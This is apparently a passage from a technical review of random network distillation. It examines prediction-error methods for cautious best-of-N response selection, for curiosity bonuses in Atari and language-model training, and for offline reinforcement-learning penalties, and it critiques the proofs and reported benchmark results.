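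This experiment supports the equivalence but doesn't test detection, because the training and test inputs came from the same distribution. It also used only ten training points, far fewer than any practical detector would use. If the equivalence held exactly, matched versions of the two methods would perform equally well, so the advantage that Ciosek and colleagues report in their image tests must come from some difference that the theory excludes.

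### Distance from the typical data

Yu and colleagues derive a more geometric result that supports caution. They represent a response by d features and assume that typical data lie in a flat subspace V with only k dimensions. In the earlier linear example, V was the first axis, with k = 1 and d = 3. The target and predictor are matrices W* and W, each with m outputs and random initial entries of variance 1/m.

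1. For a typical input y, the gradient of the squared error is 2(W − W*)yyᵀ. Any direction v perpendicular to V satisfies yᵀv = 0, so no training step changes what W does to v.
2. Within V, training continues until W and W* agree.
3. Split a new input into a part in V and a perpendicular part v. The first part contributes no error, so the prediction error is ‖(W₀ − W*)v‖², where W₀ is the predictor before training.
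4. Each entry of W₀ − W* is the difference of two independent numbers with variance 1/m, so its variance is 2/m. Over m outputs, the expected error is m × (2/m) × ‖v‖² = 2‖v‖².

The length of v is the input's distance from the typical subspace V. In this model, the prediction error therefore measures the square of that distance and does not depend on where the input lies within V.

The proposition that Yu and colleagues print differs from this derivation in two ways. With probability at least 1 − δ, it places the error for every input between

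(1 − C√((k + log(1/δ))/m))² ‖v‖² and (1 + C√((k + log(1/δ))/m))² ‖v‖²,

where C is an unspecified constant. The first difference is the missing factor of 2. It does little harm, because a user can halve the weight on the penalty.

The second difference changes how many outputs the detector needs. The random matrix in step 3 acts on the d − k directions outside V, so d − k should replace k in the bound. Suppose d = 10,000, k = 10 and m = 1,000. The 1,000 outputs can detect at most 1,000 of the 9,990 directions outside V, so at least 8,990 independent directions have zero error, even though m is a hundred times k and seems ample under the printed bound. A guarantee for every input requires m to be well above d − k.

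For a single input chosen in advance, 1,000 outputs are plenty, because the input's prediction error then has a relative standard deviation of √(2/1,000), or about 4.5%. The guarantee for every input matters because best-of-N selects responses with a high score and a low penalty, so it may favour those that lie partly in blind directions.

Yu and colleagues extend the result to networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero. They train only the hidden layer's incoming weights. For a single network with m hidden units, the error lies roughly between c‖v‖² and ‖v‖², where c is 1/4 in the proof. Both bounds have a margin that grows with ‖y‖²√(d log(dm/δ)/m). With d = 1,000, a million hidden units, δ = 0.05 and the unspecified constant set to 1, the full margin is about 18% of ‖y‖². The lower bound is then positive only for inputs with more than 70% of their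 squared length outside V.

This extension assumes that the predictor matches the target perfectly on V. The proof also uses the stronger condition that the two networks' hidden weights agree there. Matching outputs don't guarantee this, because networks with different hidden weights can compute the same function.

### From distance to choosing a response

To connect the prediction error with best-of-N, Yu and colleagues assume that the features of the candidate responses are normally distributed around zero. In their model, true quality is a linear function of the part of the features in V. The reward model scores that part correctly but adds a spurious term b·v that depends on the part outside V.

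The proofs also need the parts inside and outside V to be uncorrelated, although the theorem doesn't list this condition. The reward model's score is then true quality plus independent normal noise. This is the case in which, as Gao and colleagues showed, selecting for a higher score still raises expected quality. Best-of-N obtains a fixed fraction of the best true quality available among the N responses,

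1/√(1 + s²),

where s is the standard deviation of the spurious term divided by that of true quality. The fraction is 71% if the two vary equally and 32% if the spurious term varies three times as much. The best available quality grows roughly as √(2 log N), so the shortfall grows too, but the quality of the selected response never falls. The model therefore describes a widening gap, and not the drop in accuracy that caution is supposed to prevent.

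In the theorem, caution subtracts λ times the unsquared prediction error. Since b·v is at most ‖b‖‖v‖, a large enough λ cancels any gain from the spurious term. The expected loss relative to the best available response is then at most about λ times the average distance of a response from V. This bound doesn't depend on N, whereas the best available quality keeps growing with N. The fraction of that quality that caution achieves therefore approaches 100% as N goes to infinity, while the fraction for best-of-N stays at 71% or 32%.

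The theorem doesn't guarantee a benefit at practical values of N. Suppose there are 100 directions outside V, each direction and true quality have variance 1, and ‖b‖ = λ = 1. The average distance from V is about 10, so the bound on caution's loss is also about 10. With N = 512, the best response has an expected quality of at most 3.5 and a random one has 0, so the bound allows caution to do worse than picking at random. It guarantees an improvement over best-of-N only when N exceeds about 10²⁵⁰. The bound is loose, so caution may well help at much smaller N, but the proof doesn't establish that.

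The problem with the number of outputs also affects the theorem. For linear networks, its lower bound on m is proportional to k(d − k)‖b‖²/log N, so it becomes easier to meet as N grows. But if m is smaller than d − k, some directions have no penalty at any N, and b will usually have a component along them. Best-of-N can keep exploiting that component, so the theorem should require m to be at least of the order of d − k.

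In practice, Yu and colleagues subtract the squared error, which is a weak penalty for small departures from V. At distance z, the spurious gain can be up to ‖b‖z, and the penalty is λz² (ignoring the factor of 2). A response can therefore still gain from the spurious term, but by at most ‖b‖²/(4λ), at z = ‖b‖/(2λ). This limit doesn't grow with N.

### How well the theorems fit caution

The theorem assumes that the predictor is trained on data confined to V and then applied to candidates that also vary outside V. In their experiments, Yu and colleagues instead train it on responses from the same language model that generates the candidates. If those responses varied in every direction, a linear predictor trained to convergence on enough of them would learn W* exactly. Its error would be zero everywhere, so selecting with caution would give the same responses as ordinary best-of-N.

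Incomplete training can reconcile the two. In a linear model with independent features, each gradient step multiplies the remaining weight gap in a given direction by 1 − 2ησ², where η is the step size and σ² is the variance of the training data in that direction. With η = 0.05, a hundred steps reduce the gap to about 0.003% of its initial size where the variance is 1, but only to 99% where the variance is 0.001. If training stops there, the well-learned directions act as an approximate V, and the error is high mainly for responses that differ from the usual ones in directions with little training variance.

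But after 100,000 steps, the second gap has also shrunk to less than 0.01%, and the signal is almost gone. On this account, caution depends on when training stops, which is not a factor in the theorem. A nonlinear predictor may keep some error for longer because it has too few examples or too little capacity, but the proofs don't cover those causes either.

The choice of target is another difference. The theorem and the ensemble equivalence both assume a random target, but caution's target is a hidden layer of the trained reward model. Part of the linear derivation still works. For a fixed W*, averaging over the predictor's random start gives an expected error of

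‖v‖² + ‖W*v‖².

The first term comes from the predictor's initial weights. The second is large in directions to which the target responds strongly. For a random target, the second term equals ‖v‖² on average, which accounts for the factor of 2. Its dependence on the target may be an advantage when the target is a reward model's features, because the rest of the reward model computes its score from them. A change that doesn't affect those features cannot distort the score, and the second term adds no penalty for it.

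The wide-network formula splits similarly. For a fixed target, the expected squared error is the ensemble's variance plus the squared gap between the target and the predictor's average extrapolation of it. This gap may be small if the target is easy to extrapolate. The exact chi-squared law no longer holds because the errors may not have mean zero. Yu and colleagues found that random targets worked much worse than reward-model features, so their theorem covers the weaker version of the method.

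Yu and colleagues describe their theorem as, to the best of their knowledge, the first theoretical guarantee for OOD detection with methods like RND. That claim is too broad, because Ciosek and colleagues had already proved two guarantees for predictors fitted to random functions and had tested the method on OOD detection. Yu and colleagues cite that work as part of a debate about whether such methods are effective, but don't discuss its guarantees. Zanger and colleagues had also derived the error's full distribution for wide networks two months before Yu and colleagues' paper appeared. Neither earlier work deals with best-of-N, so the narrower claim to the first such result for choosing among responses is more plausible.

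## Curiosity bonuses that reward prediction error

A reinforcement-learning agent improves by repeating actions that led to reward, so it can't start learning until it earns its first reward. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, rewards can be hundreds of steps apart. Burda and colleagues note that an agent acting at random finds the first key once every few hundred thousand steps and leaves the first room once every few million.

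A bonus gives the agent something to learn from in the meantime. At step t it receives

rₜ = eₜ + iₜ,

where eₜ is the task reward, usually zero, and iₜ is the bonus, which should be high in unfamiliar places and low in familiar ones.

### Visit counts and prediction error

The simplest bonus depends on n, the number of times the agent has visited the current state. Common choices are 1/n and 1/√n, so the bonus for the fourth visit is a quarter or a half of the bonus for the first. Plain counts are of little use when each state is an image, because almost no image recurs exactly. Pseudo-counts instead use a model that estimates how common each kind of image is. The bonus depends on how much a visit changes that estimate, so earlier visits to similar images also count. In 2016 a pseudo-count method explored 15 rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge*.

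Prediction error can replace the visit count. If an RND predictor has a separate weight for every state and takes one gradient descent step with step size 0.05 per visit, each visit shrinks the gap between predictor and target by 10%. The squared error after n visits is then 0.81ⁿ times its starting value. After ten visits 12% remains, and after fifty 0.003%, while a bonus of 1/√n would still be at 32% and 14%. In this simple case, the error ranks states as a count would if they start with equal errors, but it fades much faster than 1/√n. A real network shares its weights among states, so a visit also lowers the error at similar states, much as it raises their pseudo-counts.

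### The Intrinsic Curiosity Module

A year before RND, Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, rewarded errors in predicting the next state. Predicting raw pixels would have made the agent curious about leaves moving in the wind, which are hard to predict and make no difference to it. Their Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM) predicts learned features instead:

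1. An encoder φ turns the current state sₜ and the next state sₜ₊₁ into features (288 numbers each in their experiments).
2. An inverse model guesses from both sets of features which action aₜ the agent took. Training it teaches the encoder to keep information that reveals the action.
3. A forward model predicts φ(sₜ₊₁) from φ(sₜ) and aₜ.
4. The bonus is (η/2)‖φ̂(sₜ₊₁) − φ(sₜ₊₁)‖², where φ̂(sₜ₊₁) is the prediction and η sets the scale.

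The inverse model also keeps the features from collapsing to a constant, which would make the forward model's error zero everywhere.

Pathak and colleagues wanted the features to represent what the agent controls and what can affect it, and to leave out everything else. The inverse model doesn't fully guarantee this. Another driver's car can hit the agent, but training doesn't require the features to represent that car if it doesn't help the model infer the agent's own action.

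Pathak and colleagues tested ICM in a maze of nine rooms built on the game *Doom*, where the only reward was 1 point for finding a vest. From a start 270 steps away, the agent learned to find the vest in every run with ICM and in none without a bonus. From 350 steps away, ICM succeeded in two of three runs, and a version that predicted pixels failed in all of them. When white noise filled 40% of the image, ICM still solved the 270-step task, while the pixel version did much worse. They also tried replacing the bonus with random numbers, and none of those agents reached the vest, which rules out the possibility that any extra reward would have helped.

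In *Super Mario Bros.*, an agent whose only reward was the curiosity bonus crossed more than 30% of the first level. It learned to dodge and kill enemies, presumably because dying early kept it from seeing anything new.

### RND on Atari games

ICM still predicts the result of an action, so randomness in that result can bring back the noisy-TV problem, which RND avoids. Burda and colleagues combined RND with PPO, a standard algorithm for training policies. In most runs, the policy played 128 copies of the game, taking 30,000 stretches of 128 actions in each. Each action lasted four frames, for a total of 1.97 billion frames.

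"Exploration by Random Network Distillation" counts future curiosity bonuses beyond "game over". If the count stopped there, the agent would avoid a risky jump towards a new room, although dying only means spending time replaying the game. The count of task rewards does stop at game over, because otherwise the agent could collect an early reward, die on purpose and collect it again. The agent therefore estimates the two future totals separately and adds them.

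With no task reward, the agent consistently found more than half of the 24 rooms on the first level of *Montezuma's Revenge*, and one run found 21. Its game score also rose, because it needed keys to reach new rooms, but the score didn't stay high because picking up the same key earns little bonus once it is familiar. With both the task reward and the curiosity bonus, the best agent often found 22 rooms and occasionally finished the level.

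Burda and colleagues compared final average scores on six games with rare rewards. The "next-state bonus" in the table comes from errors in predicting random features of the next screen.

| Game | RND | PPO, no bonus | Next-state bonus | Best earlier result | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Gravitar* | 3,906 | 3,426 | 3,371 | 2,209 | 3,351 |
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 8,152 | 2,497 | 400 | 3,700 | 4,753 |
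| *Pitfall!* | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6,464 |
| *Private Eye* | 8,666 | 105 | 33 | 15,806 | 69,571 |
| *Solaris* | 3,282 | 3,387 | 3,246 | 12,380 | 12,327 |
| *Venture* | 1,859 | 0 | 1,712 | 1,813 | 1,188 |

RND scored much higher than plain PPO in three games and made little or no difference in the others. In *Pitfall!* no method found any positive reward. The *Venture* result mainly supports curiosity bonuses in general, because the next-state bonus did almost as well there. RND's choice of what to predict gave a large advantage only in *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*.

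Scores on *Montezuma's Revenge* also vary a lot between runs. Burda and colleagues attribute this to early all-or-nothing choices, such as whether the agent leaves the first room to the left or the right. The average score rose to 10,070 when the agent got more experience, with 16 billion frames from 1,024 parallel copies of the game.

### The exploration loop and its faults

These results depend on a feedback loop. High error in a new place makes the actions that lead there more rewarding, so the agent goes there more often. The predictor trains on those visits, its error there falls, and places further on then offer the larger bonus. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) lists four ingredients that recur in definitions of computational curiosity: a predictor that can learn, updates from current experience, a reward based on the predictor's improvement, and actions chosen in response to that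 reward. RND has all but the third, because it rewards the error itself. This difference matters less for RND than for next-state prediction, because with a fixed target, high error usually means the predictor can still improve there.

The loop works only if the policy learns from a bonus before it disappears. When Burda and colleagues increased the number of copies of the game from 32 to 128, they trained the predictor on a random quarter of the experience. The policy had four times as much data to learn from, but the bonus faded no faster than before.

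Pathak and colleagues found that an agent can get worse with further training if its curiosity bonus runs out. An agent trained on the first level of *Super Mario Bros.* covered an average distance of 319 on the third level with no further training. After more training on the third level, with curiosity as the only reward, it covered 98. The agent could not get past a difficult point, and everything before that point had become familiar, so it received almost no reward and its policy slowly degraded.

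A bonus can also fade unevenly. Suppose an agent explores the first half of two corridors before it reaches the end of either. The error near both entrances is now close to zero, so no bonuses guide the agent back to the unexplored halves. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues call this detachment in *First Return, Then Explore* (2021). Two equally unfamiliar places can also start with different errors by chance, which adds to the unevenness.

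Other faults remain even when the bonus lasts. Burda and colleagues' agent often kept jumping back and forth over a moving skull or stepping between laser gates once it had collected the task rewards it could reliably get. Burda and colleagues suggest that such dangerous moments stay rare in the training data because they are hard to reach, which would keep the error high. The agent also rarely saved keys. The first level has six doors but only four keys, and the last room lies behind two doors, so finishing the level means leaving easier doors shut. The bonus for saving keys came much later and was too small to outweigh the immediate reward for opening a door.

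Later methods addressed some of these faults. *Agent57* (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) combined RND error with a second measure of novelty that resets each episode, so a familiar place can earn a bonus again. It scored above the standard human benchmark on all 57 games of the usual Atari set. Go-Explore (Ecoffet and colleagues) keeps an archive of places it has reached and returns to one before exploring further. It averaged more than 40,000 points on *Montezuma's Revenge*, but its main version returns by reloading a saved game, which many real tasks don't allow. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) goes back to rewarding improvement in the predictor, measured over all the transitions the agent has visited instead of only the current one.

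### Curiosity bonuses for reasoning

Reward is similarly scarce when language models train on problems with checkable answers. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method, the model writes several answers to one question and a checker scores them. Each answer's advantage is its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If all the answers are wrong and score the same, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

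*Navigate the Unknown* (Gao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) adds an RND bonus. The target and predictor are small networks that take the question and answer as input, with their own 16-number word embeddings, and use nothing from the language model. They process each complete answer once. Computing an error after every word gave much worse results. That method would turn five answers of 253 to 701 tokens into 2,434 training inputs for the predictor, and short beginnings would dominate them because every answer has one.

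Gao, Pan and colleagues add the bonus only to wrong answers, after computing the advantages. If one of five answers scores 1 and the others score 0, the advantages are 2 for the correct answer and −0.5 for each wrong one. The largest possible bonus is 0.5, so it can raise the advantage of an unusual wrong answer to zero, and training then no longer makes that answer less likely. If all five answers are wrong, the bonus makes the unusual ones more likely. The bonus shrinks as training proceeds, which limits how long training favors novel mistakes.

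The main tests used a language model with 3 billion parameters. In Countdown, the model must combine given numbers to reach a target number. AIME is a mathematics competition. DAPO is a refinement of GRPO.

| Test | Training method | Accuracy without bonus | Accuracy with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | GRPO | 80.8% | 82.5% |
| Countdown, three or four numbers | GRPO | 67.1% | 71.3% |
| Countdown, four numbers | PPO | 33.1% | 38.1% |
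| Countdown, four numbers | GRPO | 38.7% | 47.4% |
| Countdown, four numbers | DAPO | 46.9% | 49.2% |
| AIME 2024 | GRPO | 30.0% | 36.7% |

The bonus helped in every test, and it helped most on the hardest version of Countdown. But on that version, GRPO with the bonus barely beat DAPO without it, so a better training method can provide much of the same gain. The AIME result, which Gao, Pan and colleagues describe as a 22% improvement, amounts to two more correct answers out of 30.

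It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from novelty. The networks have a single output, and in the wide-network theory such an error ranks two inputs wrongly 39% of the time even when one has twice the uncertainty of the other. The signal therefore seems noisy, though the figure is only a rough guide because these networks are tiny and keep training. Any positive bonus for wrong answers also reduces their penalty, whether or not it tracks novelty. Random bonuses of the same size would separate the two effects, as they did for ICM, but Gao, Pan and colleagues report no such test. They show that the predictor's error falls more slowly with the bonus and take this as a sign of more varied answers, but this is weak evidence because the bonus directly rewards answers with high error.

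### Curiosity bonuses for varied responses

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to score well on a reward model, and tends to make its responses more alike. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Sun, Chai and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of ICM to counter this. A small encoder computes features from the last hidden layer of the language model as it was before RLHF. A forward model takes the current features and the next token, and predicts what the features will be once that token is added to the text. The prediction error becomes a bonus only if the chosen token was not the most probable one, which happens for about 20% of tokens.

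Their description includes no inverse model. If the forward model's loss also trains the encoder, nothing in that loss prevents the features from collapsing, so the error could fall even if the text had not become familiar.

The method increased the variety of responses. Sun and colleagues sampled ten responses to each prompt and measured the share of distinct word sequences among them. For a 2-billion-parameter model that summarised posts, the share rose from 0.21 with ordinary RLHF to 0.28, and the average reward-model score rose from 0.90 to 0.95. The share had been 0.40 before RLHF, so the bonus recovered a little over a third of the loss. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the share rose only from 0.12 to 0.14. An alternative method that directly rewards differences between responses gave the larger model a slightly higher share (0.145 against 0.136) but a lower reward-model score.

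The reward model that scored these responses was also used in training, so the scores cannot show whether the bonus led to reward hacking. Results on MT-Bench, a set of general questions graded by GPT-4, are more reassuring. All four models trained with the bonus scored higher than their RLHF counterparts, by 0.1 to 0.5 points out of 10. Restricting the bonus to some tokens also seems to matter. When Sun and colleagues gave it for every token in the summarisation task, variety stayed about the same and the reward-model score fell from 0.95 to 0.88.

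### Successors and the question of features

*Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (2026) applies RND to the hidden states of the language model being trained. Each of several layers has its own small random target network and a predictor that trains continuously. In preliminary tests, several middle layers gave a cleaner signal than the last layer alone. RND seemed especially effective, but the method improved on DAPO in mathematics with every novelty bonus tried. Part of the benefit may therefore come from separating exploration from the main training rather than from prediction error.

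*Large Language Models Explore by Latent Distilling* (2026) uses prediction error to guide the model as it writes, without a training reward. A second network predicts the model's deep-layer hidden state. The method raises the probability of tokens whose output weights point in the same direction as the difference between the actual and predicted states. It aims to favour new lines of reasoning over new wording.

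Other recent bonuses measure novelty in different ways:

- *Count Counts* (2025) returns to visit counts, with a counting method that scales to language models, and reports gains over strong baselines in mathematics and database queries.
- *ExTra* (2026) compares an answer's embedding with those of the six most recent correct answers to the same prompt.
- *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) rewards answers whose least expected tokens are very improbable under a frozen earlier version of the model. Only correct answers qualify, the reverse of the rule that Gao, Pan and colleagues use. The frozen model keeps the standard of novelty stable, but it also breaks the exploration loop, since an answer doesn't become less novel when the model repeats it.

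Yu and colleagues call the results of Gao, Pan and colleagues mixed, and believe the curiosity module did poorly because it was trained from scratch and not on top of pretrained features. They are right about how the module was trained, but "mixed" doesn't fit the February 2026 version of the paper, in which the bonus beat the baseline in every test. Only the word-by-word version clearly failed there, which Gao, Pan and colleagues attribute to the excess of short beginnings.

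Yu and colleagues' evidence for their explanation comes from experiments on caution, a penalty on responses from a fixed language model, computed with a predictor that had stopped learning. In those experiments, reward-model features worked much better as a target than random ones. A curiosity bonus may not need equally good features, because the predictor trains on the places the agent visits, which can correct a poor estimate of novelty. Burda and colleagues cite earlier work on games in which agents using next-state prediction typically explored as well with random features as with any others. Yu and colleagues' tests also suggest that pretrained parts don't always help the predictor, since predictors that kept their embeddings frozen did slightly worse than those that trained them.

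*Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* comes closest to what Yu and colleagues propose, and its improvement over DAPO is encouraging. But it differs from the work of Gao, Pan and colleagues in many ways besides the features, including the training method, tasks and number of predictors. A fair test would be to train the same language model twice with the same bonus rule, using an RND module that reads raw tokens in one run and hidden states in the other. None of these papers includes that comparison, so the explanation remains a plausible guess.

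## Penalties that treat prediction error as uncertainty

An exploring agent that overrates an unfamiliar action will try it and correct the estimate. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns a policy from a fixed dataset, with no new trials. This suits fields such as healthcare and driving, where experiments would be dangerous. But if the agent overrates an action that the dataset doesn't contain, nothing during training corrects the mistake. The usual remedy is pessimism, which means judging an option by its estimated value minus a penalty for uncertainty.

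Suppose option A has an estimated value of 1.0 with uncertainty 0.1, and option B has 1.2 with uncertainty 0.6. Adding the uncertainty ranks B higher, at 1.8 to 1.1. Subtracting it ranks A higher, at 0.9 to 0.6. Suppose also that A is worth its estimate. If B is really worth only 0.6, an exploring agent that picks B loses 0.4 compared with A, lowers its estimate and switches. An agent that picks B but cannot learn from the result loses 0.4 every time it faces the choice. If B is really worth 1.8, the exploring agent finds out and then gains 0.8 each time, while a pessimistic agent, which subtracts the uncertainty, keeps picking A and never learns that B is better.

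Uncertainty alone doesn't justify the penalty. If B's estimate is as likely to be too low as too high, B is still worth 1.2 on average, so it is the better choice even for an agent with only one try. The argument for subtracting a penalty depends on the agent choosing the highest of many estimates. Suppose 100 unfamiliar actions are each worth 0.8, and the agent's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.6. The highest estimate will be about 2.3 on average, so the agent prefers that action to a familiar one worth 1.0 and loses 0.2. Subtracting one standard deviation leaves 1.7, which is still above 1.0. The agent chooses the familiar action only if the penalty exceeds about 2.2 standard deviations, and more candidates would require a larger penalty.

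### Where the penalty has to act

An offline agent usually learns a function Q(s, a), which estimates the total future reward after action a in state s. For each recorded step with reward r and next state s′, training moves Q(s, a) towards

r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that discounts later rewards. The maximum includes actions that the dataset doesn't contain, and it tends to pick the ones that the network overrates.

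For example, suppose a recorded action earns no reward and leads to a state where the dataset contains one action, with a Q-value of 1.0. The network assigns a Q-value of 2.0 to an unrecorded action there. With γ = 0.9, the target for the first action is 1.8 instead of 0.9. The step before it then gets a target of 1.62 instead of 0.81, and the error keeps spreading to earlier steps.

Rezaeifar, Dadashi and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning as Anti-Exploration*, proposed taking a curiosity bonus b and subtracting it. The obvious place to subtract it is the reward, but they point out that this would have almost no effect. Training uses the rewards of recorded actions only, and b is close to zero for those. They subtract it from the value of the next action instead:

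r + γ max [Q(s′, a′) − b(s′, a′)].

In the example, let b be 0.05 for recorded actions and 1.5 for the unrecorded one. Subtracting b from the reward gives a target of −0.05 + 0.9 × 2.0 = 1.75, which is nearly as bad as before. Subtracting b from the next action's value instead lowers the recorded action's value to 0.95 and the unrecorded one's to 0.5, so the target becomes 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.86.

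The two versions would lead to the same policy if the agent could compute exact values for every possible state and action, because the unrecorded action would then receive its own update and penalty. A fixed dataset provides no such update, so the placement of the penalty affects the policy.

In robot control, an action is a list of continuous numbers, so the agent cannot check every action to find the one with the highest score. Instead, a second network, the policy, outputs an action. Rezaeifar and colleagues therefore also subtract b from the score that the policy learns to maximise.

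They connect this penalty with an older approach that keeps the learned policy close to the one that produced the data. Any penalty b defines a reference policy that chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(−βb/τ), where β and τ are positive constants. As τ approaches zero, penalising the KL divergence from this reference policy becomes equivalent to subtracting b, up to scale, provided each state has some action with no penalty. Anti-exploration therefore keeps the policy close to the data, with closeness defined by the novelty detector.

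### An autoencoder that worked and an RND that didn't

Rezaeifar and colleagues computed their penalty with a conditional variational autoencoder (CVAE). Its encoder turns a state and an action into a distribution over 12 numbers, and its decoder reconstructs the action from the state and a sample from that distribution. A term in the training loss limits how much information the numbers carry, which discourages the network from copying every action it receives. The penalty is the squared distance between the action and its reconstruction, times a weight. The network therefore has to reproduce the action itself rather than the output of a random target.

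They tested the CVAE penalty on D4RL, a standard set of offline datasets with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets 100. On twelve datasets of simulated walking and running, it averaged 50.3. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), which lowers the estimated values of unrecorded actions without measuring how unfamiliar each one is, averaged 52.3. On twelve datasets for a simulated hand, the CVAE penalty averaged 42.6 and CQL 40.3. Both gaps are small compared with the CVAE penalty's standard deviation between runs, which averaged more than 8 points. Plain imitation of the recorded actions scored 25.0 on the walking and running datasets and 36.7 on the hand datasets, so the penalty's benefit over imitation was much clearer for walking and running.

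Rezaeifar and colleagues report that RND, which would have been the natural choice of penalty, performed poorly. They compared errors on recorded actions with errors on random actions, recorded actions with added noise, and recorded actions shuffled among states. The CVAE's errors were mostly higher on the altered actions, while RND's barely differed. They suggested that random networks extract meaningful features from images, as in video games, but not from the numbers that describe a robot's joints and movements.

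### Discrimination and slope

Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues (*Anti-Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, 2023) repeated the comparison on the same walking dataset and got a very different result. Their RND gave clearly higher errors to random and noisy actions, separating them from the dataset's actions about as well as an ensemble of 25 Q-networks did. They also found that the predictor in Rezaeifar and colleagues' public code had two fewer layers than the target. A predictor too small to match the target has high errors on typical data too, which would hide the difference between typical and atypical actions.

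This explanation is plausible but unproven, because Rezaeifar and colleagues didn't publish the settings behind their RND results. The repeat experiment also covers only random and noisy actions. Shuffled actions are probably harder to detect, since each action is familiar by itself and only its combination with the state is new.

Better discrimination didn't make RND a good penalty. When Nikulin and colleagues added it to the standard algorithm Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), the agent still scored below CQL. They suspected that the policy could not learn to choose low-error actions. A policy network learns by following the slope of Q − αb, where α is the weight of the penalty. The error can be high for the actions it should penalize and still have a slope that points in the wrong direction. A procedure that only ranks a fixed list of candidates avoids this problem because it doesn't use the slope.

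To test their suspicion, they removed Q and trained policies to minimise almost only the error. Recorded actions have the lowest errors, so these policies should have learned to imitate the data. With the usual design, the policies' errors stayed far above those of recorded actions, and their actions sometimes moved further from the recorded ones.

The usual design joins the state and the action into one list and feeds it to the network. The alternative that worked best was feature-wise linear modulation (FiLM). The main network takes only the action as input, and the state rescales and shifts the hidden values h:

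g(s) ⊙ h + c(s),

where ⊙ multiplies matching entries, and g and c are learned or random functions of the state. If h = (1, 2), a state with g = (3, 0.5) and c = (0, 1) turns it into (3, 2), and a state with g = (−1, 2) and c = (0, 0) turns it into (−1, 4). With FiLM in the target network, the policy reached low errors and imitated the data.

In a small problem with four states and two-dimensional actions, FiLM gave smooth slopes that pointed to the lowest error from everywhere, while the joined list gave noisy slopes that pointed there only from nearby.

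Nikulin and colleagues gave the predictor a bilinear first layer, which multiplies state numbers by action numbers. With a FiLM target, this predictor averaged 99.9 on six datasets, compared with 95.0 for a FiLM predictor and 89.6 for one that used the joined list. They kept the predictor about as large as the target. Burda and colleagues had used a larger predictor, but on these tasks a larger one sometimes matched the target on unfamiliar actions too.

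### Scores against ensembles

The resulting method, SAC-RND, is competitive with ensembles of Q-networks (critics). The table gives the average D4RL scores that Nikulin and colleagues report. "Gym" covers simulated walking, running and hopping, and in AntMaze a four-legged robot navigates a maze. RORL has no scores for three of the 18 Gym datasets, so the middle column averages the other 15 for every method.

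| Method | Source of pessimism | Gym, 18 datasets | Gym, 15 datasets | AntMaze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-RND | RND error | 85.2 | 82.3 | 76.6 |
| SAC-N | up to 500 critics | 84.4 | 82.5 | none |
| EDAC | up to 50 critics | 85.2 | 82.9 | none |
| RORL | up to 20 critics | – | 85.7 | 65.2 |
| MSG | ensemble | – | – | 83.6 |
| CQL | lower values for unrecorded actions | 73.6 | 70.2 | 50.6 |

Nikulin and colleagues describe SAC-RND as only slightly behind RORL, but they compare its average over 18 datasets with RORL's over 15. On those 15 datasets, SAC-RND trails RORL by 3.4 points. It still matches the two larger ensembles and clearly beats CQL. In AntMaze it comes second to MSG, but its results there are less certain because each dataset had only four runs and the standard deviation reached 35.7 points on one maze.

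SAC-RND's speed advantage over SAC with an ensemble of critics depends on the number of critics. A million training updates took SAC-RND about 20 minutes, roughly the same as SAC with ten critics. SAC took 97 minutes with 100 critics and about seven hours with 500.

SAC-RND's scores also depend on choosing α well. Nikulin and colleagues picked the best value for each dataset, which ranged from 0.1 to 25 in the Gym tasks. They estimate that finding a satisfactory setting requires trying at least five policies in the environment, the kind of trial offline learning is meant to avoid. Rezaeifar and colleagues had used one pair of weights for all walking and running tasks and another for the hand, after scaling all rewards to between 0 and 1.

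### Later refinements

*Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation* (Yang, Tao and colleagues, 2024) identifies two weaknesses in RND. Before training, equally unfamiliar inputs have different errors by chance. After long training, errors on common and rare inputs are all close to zero, so they no longer show how much data supports an action. The second weakness matters more for a penalty, because the predictor finishes training before the policy uses it.

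Their method, DRND, has several fixed random targets. Each time an input comes up in training, the predictor learns from one target chosen at random. After n such draws, its best prediction f is the average of n random values. If the targets' outputs have mean μ and variance v, the expected value of f² is μ² + v/n, so

(f² − μ²)/v

is an unbiased estimate of 1/n. The full bonus or penalty combines the square root of this estimate with the squared distance between f and μ.

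A single estimate of 1/n can be far off. Suppose two targets output 1 and 3, so that μ = 2 and v = 1. After the four draws 1, 3, 3 and 3, f is 2.5 and the estimate is 2.25, although the true value is 0.25. The draws 1, 1, 1 and 3 give an estimate of −1.75. Averaging over many outputs can reduce this noise.

Yang and colleagues report averages of 86.0 on Gym and 76.0 on AntMaze over ten runs. For SAC-RND they list 82.6 and 60.9, taken from a later paper led by Tarasov, one of Nikulin's co-authors. That AntMaze score is almost 16 points below the original one and barely above the 58.3 of IQL, which avoids evaluating unrecorded actions. Because the results vary so much, the original four runs may have been lucky, although some settings may also differ. The same comparison includes ReBRAC, which has no novelty detector and penalises the distance between the policy's action and the recorded one.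 ReBRAC scored 81.2 on Gym and 76.8 on AntMaze, so on these benchmarks a good novelty detector adds little or nothing to a well-tuned rule of staying close to recorded actions.

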